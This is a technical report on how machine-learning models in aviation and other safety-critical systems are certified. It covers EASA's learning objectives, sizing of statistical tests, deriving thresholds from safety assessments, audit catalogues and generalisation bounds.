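# Stability, generalisation, robustness and reproducibility of machine-learning models under certification

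## What certification asks of a trained model

In certification, an authority decides from evidence whether a product is safe enough to enter service. For example, a company that wants to put a new flight computer into an airliner has to show how it developed the computer, what its tests covered and what a failure could do to the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines that evidence in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration does so in the United States. Regulators call the company the applicant. The assessor is whoever judges the evidence, and need not work for a public authority. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses "certification" in a broad sense that does not assume an external authority.

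A machine-learning model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by a training program using examples. Nobody writes down the model's behaviour, so an assessor cannot check it against a written design. Assessors in aviation, where the guidance is most developed, therefore ask for evidence of four properties. The model should be stable (small changes make small differences), it should generalise (it works on inputs that were not among its training examples) and it should be robust (it performs acceptably under adverse inputs). Its training should also be reproducible, meaning that repeating it gives the same model or an equivalent one.

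### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, arranges the evidence for ordinary programs as a chain. At the top stand the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do as seen from outside. The developer derives them from the requirements on the whole system and from its safety assessment. Under them come the software low-level requirements, which state how the software does it, in enough detail that a programmer can write the source code without asking for more. (The word "software" matters. Engineers also use "low-level requirement" more broadly, for any requirement that one defined measurement or proof can settle.)

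For an alert that warns the crew when the aircraft strays from its selected altitude, a high-level requirement might be to alert when the deviation exceeds 300 feet. The software low-level requirements might have the program calculate the absolute difference between the actual and selected altitudes every tenth of a second, and raise the alert after three consecutive results above 300 feet. A few lines of code implement this. A reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines, or any line back to its requirement, and a line with no requirement must be removed or justified. Tests then check the program against both levels of requirements, and coverage measurements show how much of the code the tests ran.

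EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, includes a visual landing guidance system among its use cases. For a similar system, which uses a camera to help a pilot find the runway, a high-level requirement is still easy to write: within a given distance of the runway, the system must locate the runway's corners to within a given number of pixels. The more detailed requirements beneath it are missing because nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixel values, what makes part of an image a runway. That is why the developer turned to machine learning. Training sets perhaps millions of parameters, none of which can be traced individually to a requirement.

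The source code passes review easily. It consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and it can be traced to a design document that describes those operations. This would be equally true if the parameters came from a network trained for a different task. Test coverage is no more informative, since a single image can run every line. An applicant could therefore satisfy the letter of the software standard without showing the assessor how well the system finds runways.

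The industry has acknowledged the problem since at least 2019, when SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard that the committee is drafting, describes the problem in two points: people cannot directly understand a model's complex design, and the low-level design that the machine develops does not trace directly to functional needs. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, said more mildly that behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

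Delseny and colleagues identify two underlying differences between machine learning and classical algorithms. Data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned component does, and learning is fundamentally stochastic, while classical solutions are essentially deterministic. Most of the evidence that regulators now want relates to one of these differences.

### Data, domain and constituent

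In supervised learning, the kind that current guidance mainly covers, every example pairs an input with the right answer: an image, say, with the true positions of the runway's corners. Training searches a family of functions *h*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the parameters, for one that comes close to the unknown target function *f*. Delseny and colleagues list three ways to miss:

- The family may contain nothing close enough to *f* (approximation error).
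- The examples are only a sample, so the function that fits them best is usually not the best function in the family (estimation error).
- The search may settle in a local minimum, short of the best fit to the examples (optimisation error).

A proof that the code computes *h*<sub>θ</sub> correctly has no bearing on any of these. Rounding errors and faulty inputs come on top.

Developers split their examples into three sets. They use training data to fit the model's parameters, and validation data to make other choices, such as the size of the network, how long to train it and which of several candidates to keep. They hold back the test data until those choices are final, then use them to verify the result. Aviation engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that the requirements are the right ones. If a team changes the model after seeing its test result, the test data have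 in effect become validation data, and the applicant needs new test data.

All this data has to represent the operational design domain (ODD), the specified range of conditions and inputs in which the model has to work. For the runway camera, the ODD would include the distance and angle of approach, the light, the visibility and the types of runway. The ODD partly replaces traceability, because an assessor who cannot trace a parameter to a requirement can still check whether the data and the tests cover the declared conditions.

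*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA expects evidence that no safety gaps exist within the operational design domain (ODD), using methods such as dividing the parameter space into small boxes and examining data density and model stability in them. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Six operating parameters with ten intervals each make a million boxes, and ten parameters make ten billion. Many of these boxes will describe combinations that never occur in flight, but someone has to justify which ones those are.

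A model also depends on other software. In the runway example, a program has to crop and scale the camera image before the network receives it, and a mistake there can make even a good model give the wrong output. SAE International and EUROCAE therefore treat one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single unit for assurance called the ML constituent. It can contain several items (pieces of hardware or software that existing standards cover) or be part of one item. Its boundary separates machine-learning work from conventional system development and safety assessment, which continue as before.

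### Train and verify, then implement and verify again

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. For machine learning EASA has drawn a W. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes it as the classical V with added phases for model training, learning assurance (the evidence about data and training) and model verification. In outline the applicant has to:

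1. write the requirements for the ML constituent and define its ODD;
2. collect, label and check the data, and divide them into the three sets;
3. choose the family of models and the training procedure, and train;
4. verify the trained model, which is the model as it leaves the training environment;
5. convert and compile it for the target hardware, which yields the deployed model (EASA's term is "inference model");
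6. verify the deployed model, integrate it, and check the whole constituent against its requirements.

Verification is repeated because step 5 can change the model. A network trained with 32-bit floating-point numbers may run on the aircraft with 8-bit integers, and then the two versions will not always give the same output. Evidence about the trained model applies to the deployed one only if the applicant shows that the differences are small enough.

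The two halves of the W also call for different kinds of judgement. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE described safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at thresholds and of accepting some error. They also held that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct or incorrect. These positions are compatible if the tolerance for error applies to the first half, which assesses how often the model gets the runway wrong, and the stricter standard applies to the second, which checks whether the aircraft runs the model that the applicant verified.

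### The four properties

Each property means that one thing should hardly change when another varies. Stability has two rows in the table because EASA asks about it separately for the learning algorithm and the trained model. The LM numbers refer to the learning management objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper.

| Property | What varies | What must stay nearly constant | EASA objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
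| Generalisation | The inputs, from the training data to unseen data from the ODD | The model's error | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | The training data, by a little | The resulting model | LM-11 |
| Stability of the trained model | The input, by small and expected fluctuations | The output | LM-12 |
| Robustness | The input, which is now adverse, unusual or deliberately chosen | Acceptable behaviour | LM-13 |
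| Reproducibility of training | Only the run: the same procedure on the same data, once more | The resulting model, exactly or in a stated sense | LM-07 |

The stability of a learning algorithm is easy to confuse with the stability of the model it returns, but neither implies the other. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same wildly oscillating function is perfectly stable, but the model is not, because even slight noise in the input can change the output greatly.

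The applicant may accept different outputs when testing a trained model for robustness than when testing it for stability. Under ordinary sensor noise, a stable model should keep the runway corners in the same place. With ice on the lens, a robust model may move them, and the right output may be that no runway is visible. Reproducibility concerns differences between training runs on identical data, which have to come from the training process itself, for instance from random starting values.

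A model can have all of these properties and still be wrong. For example, a model that reports "no runway" for every image is stable, robust to noise and identical after every training run. Its generalisation gap, the difference between its error on the training data and its expected error over the ODD, is also close to zero, because the two errors are about the same. The applicant therefore needs a performance requirement as well, and generalisation in the full sense means meeting that requirement on ODD data the model has not seen.

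There is some disagreement about what evidence could be enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. This is right for a claim about every input in the ODD, and it is the main reason for interest in mathematical proof. But a claim about the expected error over the ODD is statistical, so a finite sample is the natural evidence for it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a stability claim for the whole ODD than against a generalisation bound.

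The available methods are also uneven in what they cover. EASA describes its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) research project as work on generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of algorithms and models. The description does not include reproducible training, although LM-07 covers it.

### How far the guidance reaches

In aviation, the amount of assurance work depends on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C has five software levels. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, level B for a hazardous one, level C for a major one and level D for a minor one, while level E software has no effect on safety. A major failure condition means, for example, a significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in the crew's workload, perhaps with some injuries. The level determines how much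 evidence the developer must produce, but it does not indicate how often the software will fail.

The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 at SAE) covers airborne systems only up to level C, with corresponding limits for ground-based air traffic management. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, and only models that no longer learn in service. It excludes information security and human factors. The applicant must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and the standard does not apply if that assessment requires a level above C. The presenters said the limit guards against the uncertainties of a novel technology.

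The runway camera might stay within level C if it only assists a pilot who can see the runway and overrule it. If it were the sole guidance for an automatic landing in fog, it would almost certainly fall outside level C, and the applicant would have to look for evidence outside the draft or redesign the system to rely less on the model.

The broken chain remains a problem under the cap at level C, because DO-178C still calls for software low-level requirements, code that traces to them and tests that reach every statement. These demands are dropped only at level D. Level C is therefore the lowest level at which a learned component has serious difficulty meeting the software standard, so the draft covers the problem where it has the lowest stakes.

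Others have drawn similar limits. The British military regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early uses in air systems rely on the most appropriate training methods, such as supervised learning from large, high-quality datasets, and that the model then stay fixed and operate within a defined ODD. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning at AI Levels 1 (assistance to a human) and 2 (human-AI teaming). These numbered levels describe how work is divided between person and machine and are unrelated to levels A to E.

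### How firm the guidance is

As of October 2026, an applicant in Europe has plenty of published material to consult but few binding requirements. EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". But the agency may refer to the material in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a particular issue within one certification project, and the LM objectives could then become conditions of that applicant's approval.

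EASA took the step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would bring the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

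EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the new issue adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3, at which a human may be present only remotely or not at all.

Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. A 27 October 2026 copy of EUROCAE's working group web page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases, which may well be what a first-time applicant most wants, are targeted for 30 June 2027.

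Labels such as LM-04 and LM-07 come from Issue 02 and could change, because EASA rearranges its objectives. Waller's slides of November 2025, for example, mark several of the ethics objectives to stay as they are and others to move into human factors. A compliance plan that cites "LM-13" should name the issue that label comes from, and the applicant and the assessor should agree early on which text they are working to.

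## Turning a property into a requirement that can be passed or failed

The four properties are too general to test directly. If an applicant promises that "the model shall be robust", no measurement can show that the promise has been broken. To turn the promise into a low-level requirement, the applicant has to define the measurement or proof and a satisfaction criterion, which is the rule for deciding which results pass.

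Suppose a camera-based detector warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about obstacles ahead. The safety assessment allows it to miss at most 1% of them, and the applicant and assessor agree that a test should show this with 99% confidence. Writing that test takes eight decisions, and their order matters because most of them depend on earlier ones.

| Decision | Left open by "the model shall be robust" | The obstacle detector |
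| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Name the property | Whether the concern is sensor noise, fog or an attacker | Generalisation: finding obstacles it has not seen before |
| 2. State the population | Which inputs count, and how common each kind is | Encounters with obstacles while taxiing, in the proportions expected in service |
| 3. State what varies, and by how much | The kind and size of the disturbance | Type of obstacle, distance, light and visibility, over the ranges in the ODD |
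| 4. Choose the metric | What to measure | Share of encounters in which no warning comes in time |
| 5. Derive the threshold | How much worse the model may get | 1% |
| 6. Choose the confidence level | How much evidence is enough | 99% |
| 7. Fix the pass rule before testing | Who decides, after seeing the results, whether they are good | No misses in 459 independent encounters |
| 8. Record coverage of the ODD | Which conditions nobody tested | Number of encounters in each condition, including the zeros |

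With conventional software, an engineer can define a property such as confidentiality without specifying how to test it. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, argue that the definition of a machine-learning property has to include the way of verifying it. In their example, a malware detector counts as robust if its recall (the share of real malware that it finds) exceeds 0.95 on samples altered to evade it. Their detector's recall on such samples was 0. A weaker attack would raise the recall without any change to the model, so the 0.95 threshold is meaningful only if the definition specifies the attack.

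The requirement must specify the test population just as carefully. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, a system that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80%. If the tester instead takes equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. A reader who does not know how the tester chose the parts therefore cannot tell which conclusion an 80% score supports.

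A percentage threshold can be ambiguous if the requirement doesn't say how to group the cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires a self-driving car to detect any stop sign on its path correctly in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. If the 95% applies to each sign separately, a car that passes has many chances to notice every sign. But if the tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty entirely and still pass.

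A miss rate is also insufficient by itself, because a detector that always warns never misses anything. The applicant needs a separate requirement that limits false warnings, with its own threshold and test.

### Every input, or a share of the inputs

A low-level requirement is either universal or statistical. A universal requirement must hold for every input in a stated set, as in "the detector shall find every obstacle in the operational design domain". A statistical requirement must hold for at least a stated share of inputs, with a stated confidence, as in "the detector shall find at least 99% of obstacles, shown with 99% confidence".

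A single counterexample shows that a model fails a universal requirement, but showing that an image model passes one takes a mathematical proof. Current methods can produce such a proof for some small sets of inputs, such as all the slightly brighter or darker versions of one image. A statistical requirement can be assessed using a random sample.

Evidence for the statistical form does not establish the universal one. If the detector finds 459 obstacles out of 459, it may still miss up to 1% of obstacles in service, and those misses could include every dark vehicle on a wet taxiway at night if such encounters are rare enough.

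Nor will the misses come and go by chance. A frozen model normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the model's probability of failure accordingly:

Pr(failure) = Σ<sub>x</sub> 1<sub>f</sub>(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service, and 1<sub>f</sub>(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The only randomness is in which inputs occur. The same detector will therefore have a higher miss rate at an airport where the inputs it gets wrong are more common, so a statistical result from one airport does not carry over to another.

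A proof can also fall short of a statistical requirement. Suppose an applicant proves that slight changes in brightness never alter the detector's output on 500 images. This is weak evidence about the ODD as a whole unless the applicant drew the images from it at random. A requirement can combine the two forms: for at least 99% of images from the ODD, no brightness change of up to 10% shall alter the detector's output. The applicant can then draw images at random, attempt the proof on each one, and use the results to estimate the share of the ODD that meets the condition.

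The same arithmetic applies when the population consists of training runs instead of inputs. If five runs out of five produce an acceptable model, the applicant can claim with 99% confidence only that at least about 40% of all such runs would.

### Why 459 cases

A detector with a true miss rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of missing nothing in *n* independent encounters. A detector with a miss rate of 1% should have no more than a 1% chance of passing the test, so *n* must satisfy 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.01. This gives *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so the applicant needs 459 encounters without a miss.

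The 99% means that a detector at or above the 1% limit will fail the test at least 99 times in 100. The probability that a detector which has passed is good enough need not be 99%, because it also depends on how many poor detectors applicants submit.

The test can give the wrong verdict in two ways. It can pass a detector that misses too much, which is the risk that the confidence level controls and that most concerns the assessor. It can also fail a detector that meets the requirement, which is the applicant's risk. With 459 encounters and no misses allowed, the applicant's risk is high. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes only about 10% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes about 63% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a true miss rate of about 0.023%, less than one-fortieth of the permitted rate.

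The applicant can reduce this risk by testing more and allowing some misses. The binomial distribution gives the sizes:

| Misses allowed | Independent encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 459 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 662 | 1% | 16% | 86% |
| 2 | 838 | 1% | 21% | 95% |

All three tests protect the assessor equally well. For a very good detector, 379 more encounters cut the risk of an undeserved failure from 37% to 5%. They help much less for a detector with a 0.5% miss rate, which would need about 3,900 encounters, with 25 misses allowed, to have a 90% chance of passing. An applicant who expects to be that close to the limit may do better to improve the detector.

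The applicant has to choose a row before the test starts. Otherwise a team that finds one miss in 459 encounters will be tempted to add 203 more encounters and use the second row. With that option, a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes 1.6% of the time, or about 2% if the team may also go on to the third row. Retraining after a failure and testing again also raises the chance of a wrong pass, even with fresh data. A team that submits ten detectors in turn, all exactly at the limit, has a nearly 10% chance that at least one will pass.

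### Correlated samples and coverage

These numbers hold only if the encounters are independent. Suppose the 459 cases are frames from nine videos, each with 51 frames of a single obstacle. If the detector finds the obstacle in one frame, it will probably find it in the next, which looks almost the same. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With *m* = 51 and ρ = 0.5, the 459 frames count as about 18 independent cases. If the detector misses none of them, the applicant can claim with 99% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 23%. If ρ = 1, the frames count as nine cases and the limit rises to 40%.

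The formula is only a rough guide when failures are this rare, and a test without misses provides no data to estimate ρ from. It is safer to count each encounter once, from when the obstacle comes into range until it is too late to warn. Even then, encounters recorded on the same day at the same airport have a lot in common, so the assessor should ask how many days and airports the test covered, as well as how many encounters.

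Even a truly random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, a sample of 459 will include about nine in fog. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These combine into 1,728 conditions, and testing each with 459 independent cases would take nearly 800,000 cases.

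The applicant therefore has to say whether the 1% is an average over the ODD or a limit within particular conditions. A practical compromise is to require the average overall and a separate limit for the few conditions that the safety assessment singles out. If fog is one of them, the applicant collects 459 encounters in fog but gives fog its true weight of 2% when estimating the overall miss rate. The coverage record should show the number of encounters in every condition, so that an assessor can see if a claim rests on only nine cases, or on none.

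### Deriving the threshold from the safety assessment

In a real project, the threshold should follow from how often the aircraft can tolerate the failure. Safety assessments already set such limits, but engineers have applied them to hardware and not to software, for which the standards require disciplined development instead. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to carry a limit down to a neural network. His example is an emergency braking system that also alerts the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. He proceeds roughly as follows:

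1. A missing alert counts as a minor failure, because the pilot is still looking out for signs. The limit for minor failures is one in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which sets out how failures of components combine, gives the sign detector a budget of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Allowing for two signs on an average flight reduces this to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The network examines 12 images of each sign before it is too late to stop. Other software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the alert fails if the network misses it in seven or more.
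4. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability *p*, the binomial distribution gives the chance of seven or more misses. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image.

A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten can be part of a system that fails only twice in 10,000 operations, because the system votes over 12 images. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they are not when successive images come from one camera. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for writing the requirements, though not for verifying them, which the applicant must do with realistic, correlated images.

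This defence works only if the applicant also verifies the limit per taxi operation. Suppose a network always finds nine signs out of ten and never finds the tenth, perhaps because it has faded. The network misses 10% of images and so meets the requirement per image, but the alert fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit per operation. If no misses are allowed, verifying the requirement per image with 99% confidence takes 44 independent images, while verifying the limit per operation takes about 23,000 independent approaches to a sign. The smaller test seems sufficient only if misses are assumed to be independent from one image to the next.

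The derivation also ignores false alarms, by assuming that the scene contains nothing that looks like a No Entry sign, and it does not address robustness. Pai says that leaving out false alarms makes the present requirements too optimistic. For an applicant, the method is still much better than picking a round number, because an assessor can question each step separately.

Paterson and colleagues also start from the number of stop signs that a car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving, perhaps judged against a careful and competent human driver. From this they derive the 95% of frames already described, a probability below 1% per frame of reporting a sign that is not there, and a position error of at most 1.2 metres. They then combine all three into one requirement, that the model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across their list of weather, light and damage conditions. Mean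 average precision is a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and accuracy of position.

Developers like a single score because it makes models easy to compare. It is risky as a safety requirement because a model can make up for missed signs by locating the others very accurately. Paterson and colleagues accept that the applicant must show that a model which reaches the score also meets the three original requirements. Testing those three directly would usually be simpler.

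### TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

Outside aviation, certification bodies have begun to make the same translation for products of many kinds. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing a catalogue for auditing machine-learning systems since 2019, together with Johannes Kepler University Linz. Schweighofer and colleagues describe its core as three demands on the applicant:

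- a definition of the application domain, including a sampling procedure that another party could follow to draw independent test cases;
- minimum performance requirements, which the applicant derives from the intended use, the law and a risk analysis;
- a statistical test of these requirements on cases drawn by that procedure.

The sampling procedure is the most useful addition to an ordinary ODD, because a list of permitted conditions shows whether an input is allowed but not how often such inputs should appear in the test.

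The catalogue's form of the test assumes that the model is not good enough unless the data show otherwise. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must be right more than 90% of the time and scores 94%. With 94 correct answers out of 100, it fails at the usual 5% level, because a model that is right only 90% of the time would do at least as well about 12% of the time. With 188 out of 200, that probability falls to about 3%, and the classifier passes. Auditors have met applicants whose test sets were too small for any confident conclusion.

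Testing more cases reduces both kinds of wrong verdict, as the table for the obstacle detector shows. The paper's statement that one cannot control both at once is true only when the number of cases is fixed.

The catalogue also requires a correction when the applicant tests several requirements on the same data, since every extra test is another chance of a false success. The correction makes sense if each result is a separate claim. It is stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing all the tests, because a model that violates one requirement must still pass the test for that requirement. In that case, the extra tests mainly increase the applicant's risk of having a compliant model rejected.

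Much still depends on the assessor. People will read the written domain definition differently, so the assessor has to decide whether the sample is representative of the domain as an "average informed user" would understand it. The catalogue borrows this standard from product liability law. Some requirements, such as whether users can control the system, have no numerical criterion. The significance level depends on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. An aviation assessor could hardly accept that, because the people on board the aircraft bear the risk.

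### The Swiss scheme

A group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX analysed 38 laws, standards and guidelines, including EASA's, and turned them into objectives, as Forster, Schilling and colleagues report in *AI Assessment in Practice*. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a process to follow, a document to write or a technical method to apply. Because the standards rarely specify which method to use, the group evaluated 95 methods for suitability and selected 50 for practical trials.

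For reliability, the scheme divides inputs into regular cases with small, expected disturbances, robustness cases with larger ones, and cases outside the domain, where the system should catch the error. An applicant who follows this division has mostly settled the first three of the eight decisions.

In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues apply part of the scheme to a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. One objective is to verify the trained model within its operational design domain. They make this testable by specifying two disturbances: camera noise with a standard deviation from 0 to 0.1, and brightness changes from −0.3 to 0.3. For each level of disturbance, they simulate every test image 1,000 times and calculate the mean accuracy and a 95% interval. When they combined the stronger levels of noise and brightness change, the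 accuracy was 0.675 ± 0.35.

The paper sets no threshold for accuracy, so the model neither passes nor fails. If the requirement were 65%, the mean accuracy would exceed it in all six reported conditions, but the lower end of the interval would exceed it in only one. The verdict would therefore depend on whether the pass rule uses the mean or the lower end.

The upper end of the interval 0.675 ± 0.35 is above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy. Also, 1,000 disturbed copies of one photograph still represent only one patient, just as the frames of one video represent one encounter. More simulations would measure the effect of noise on these photographs more precisely, but the applicant needs data from more patients to learn how the results extend beyond the patients already photographed.

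In this scheme the applicant chooses the metrics, states the expected performance, justifies both and makes the initial risk assessment, which the certifier then checks. The certifier therefore has to judge whether the metric reflects the harm, whether the ranges match real cameras and clinics, and whether the expected performance is good enough. The list of methods helps the applicant decide how to measure performance, but not how good the result must be. For that, the applicant needs a derivation like Pai's, starting from what a missed melanoma does to a patient.

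## Demonstrating generalisation

The obstacle detector's test in the previous section gives evidence of generalisation, because none of the 459 encounters were among the training examples. EASA's objectives instead concern how much the error in operation could differ from the error that the developer measures on the training data.

### The bound that LM-04 asks for

Objective LM-04 is one sentence long: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA defines the generalisation gap of a model *f*, trained on a data set *D*, as

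G(*f*, *D*) = |E<sub>out</sub>(*f*, *m*) − E<sub>in</sub>(*f*, *D*, *m*)|

Here *m* is the error metric, for example the share of obstacles missed. E<sub>in</sub> is the error on the training data, which the developer can calculate. E<sub>out</sub> is the expected error in operation, which nobody can observe directly. The applicant has to show that

P(G(*f*, *D*) < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the gap that the applicant can tolerate and δ is the tolerated probability of exceeding it. The probability comes from the drawing of the training data. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, imagine that many teams each draw a training set of the same size from the ODD and train a model in the same way. More than 99% of them should end up with a gap below 0.01. Nobody can tell whether a particular applicant is among the others.

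The assessor judges the model by adding the bound to the training error. If the detector misses 0.3% of the obstacles in its training data and ε is 0.005, it should miss less than 0.8% in operation, which is within the limit of 1%. If ε is 0.5, the sum is 50.3%, which is too high to show that the detector meets the limit, even though the applicant has provided a quantifiable bound.

LM-04 sets no maximum for ε, and neither does LM-14, under which the applicant verifies the bound on the test data. A loose bound is easier to verify than a tight one, so the applicant has to derive ε from the safety assessment, like any other threshold. In slides for a stakeholder conference, EASA (2024) said the guarantees from LM-04 could support the safety case, but they can do so only if ε is small enough to matter there.

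*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) explains that generalisation, as defined in the draft ED-324, requires the ML constituent to meet its performance requirements on any data not used in development. The definition does not refer to the training error. Valot and colleagues extend it to all requirements, including those on data processing, stability and robustness. For example, they scale each input by the range of its sensor, so that the scaling also works for values that no data set contains.

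This is a sensible extension, because a constituent that fails on new data for any reason is unsafe. But it combines statistical requirements with universal ones. Valot and colleagues check the average error in the helicopter's weight on a sample, and prove mathematically that no input within the specified ranges will make the arithmetic overflow. The rest of this section is about performance.

### Bounds from the complexity of the model

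A family of functions that can fit almost any data will also fit the chance patterns in a particular training set. Statistical learning theory measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three suitably placed points in every possible way but cannot do this for any set of four.

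The concept paper gives this bound, in which *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the VC dimension:

G < √( (*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n* )

Suppose that *d* and *n* are both one million and δ is 0.01. The numerator is about 693,152, dividing by *n* gives 0.693, and the square root is 0.83. A model with no errors on its training data could therefore be wrong up to 83% of the time in operation. (Textbook versions have slightly larger constants and give 1.30, which is more than the highest possible error rate.) To bring the bound down to 0.01, the applicant would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> examples, which would take nearly 4,000 years to collect with a camera taking one picture a second.

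More careful mathematics cannot shrink a generalisation bound much if the bound depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the EASA research project on approval methods, describes experiments in which deep networks learned to reproduce random labels on images. Such a network has almost no training error, but it can only guess on new images. The same network trained on the true labels may work well. A bound that ignores the labels has to cover both cases, so it must be large.

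EASA concluded that generalisation bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It left open the possibility that applicants might soon use tighter bounds. The main candidates for these depend on what the network actually learned.

PAC-Bayes bounds do this by comparing two probability distributions over the model's parameters. The developer chooses the first, π, before seeing the data, and uses the second, ρ, to describe the outcome of training. One version, due to McAllester, limits the gap to

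√( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln *n* + 8) / (2*n* − 1) )

where KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the model from the starting distribution. A huge network can in principle have a small bound if training moves it only a little. But even if training moves it nowhere, the other terms remain, and with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence this version cannot go below 0.018. It also limits the average error of models drawn at random from ρ, whereas the aircraft carries one fixed model. The applicant would have to connect the two.

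Compression bounds work because many trained networks tolerate noise inside their layers. A developer can replace such a network with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs, then apply a bound suited to the simpler network. The guarantee covers only the compressed network, so the applicant should either deploy that version or show how closely the two agree. Other bounds are based on the stability of the learning algorithm, which the next section covers.

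### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) calculated several of these bounds for real networks. It began with FashionMNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It used three convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and three fully connected ones. It calculated bounds before training, from cautious assumptions about the parameters, and again after training, from their actual values.

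The bounds limit the gap in cross-entropy loss, which is 0 when the model is certain of the right class and 2.3 when it gives all ten classes the same probability. The consortium wanted a gap of no more than 0.4. At 95% confidence, McAllester's bound came out as follows:

| Network | Parameters | Bound before training | Bound after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional 1 | 1.50 million | 7 | 1.8 |
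| Convolutional 2 | 1.23 million | 6 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional 3 | 8.31 million | 17 | 2.9 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.57 million | 4 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected 2 | 22.47 million | 28 | 4.9 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.64 million | 11 | 2.4 |

The 1.2 in this table was the lowest value after training across nine kinds of bound. The consortium measured gaps of at most 0.4 on properly trained networks. All the networks therefore satisfied LM-14, but the consortium acknowledged that this gave no confidence in their performance on new data.

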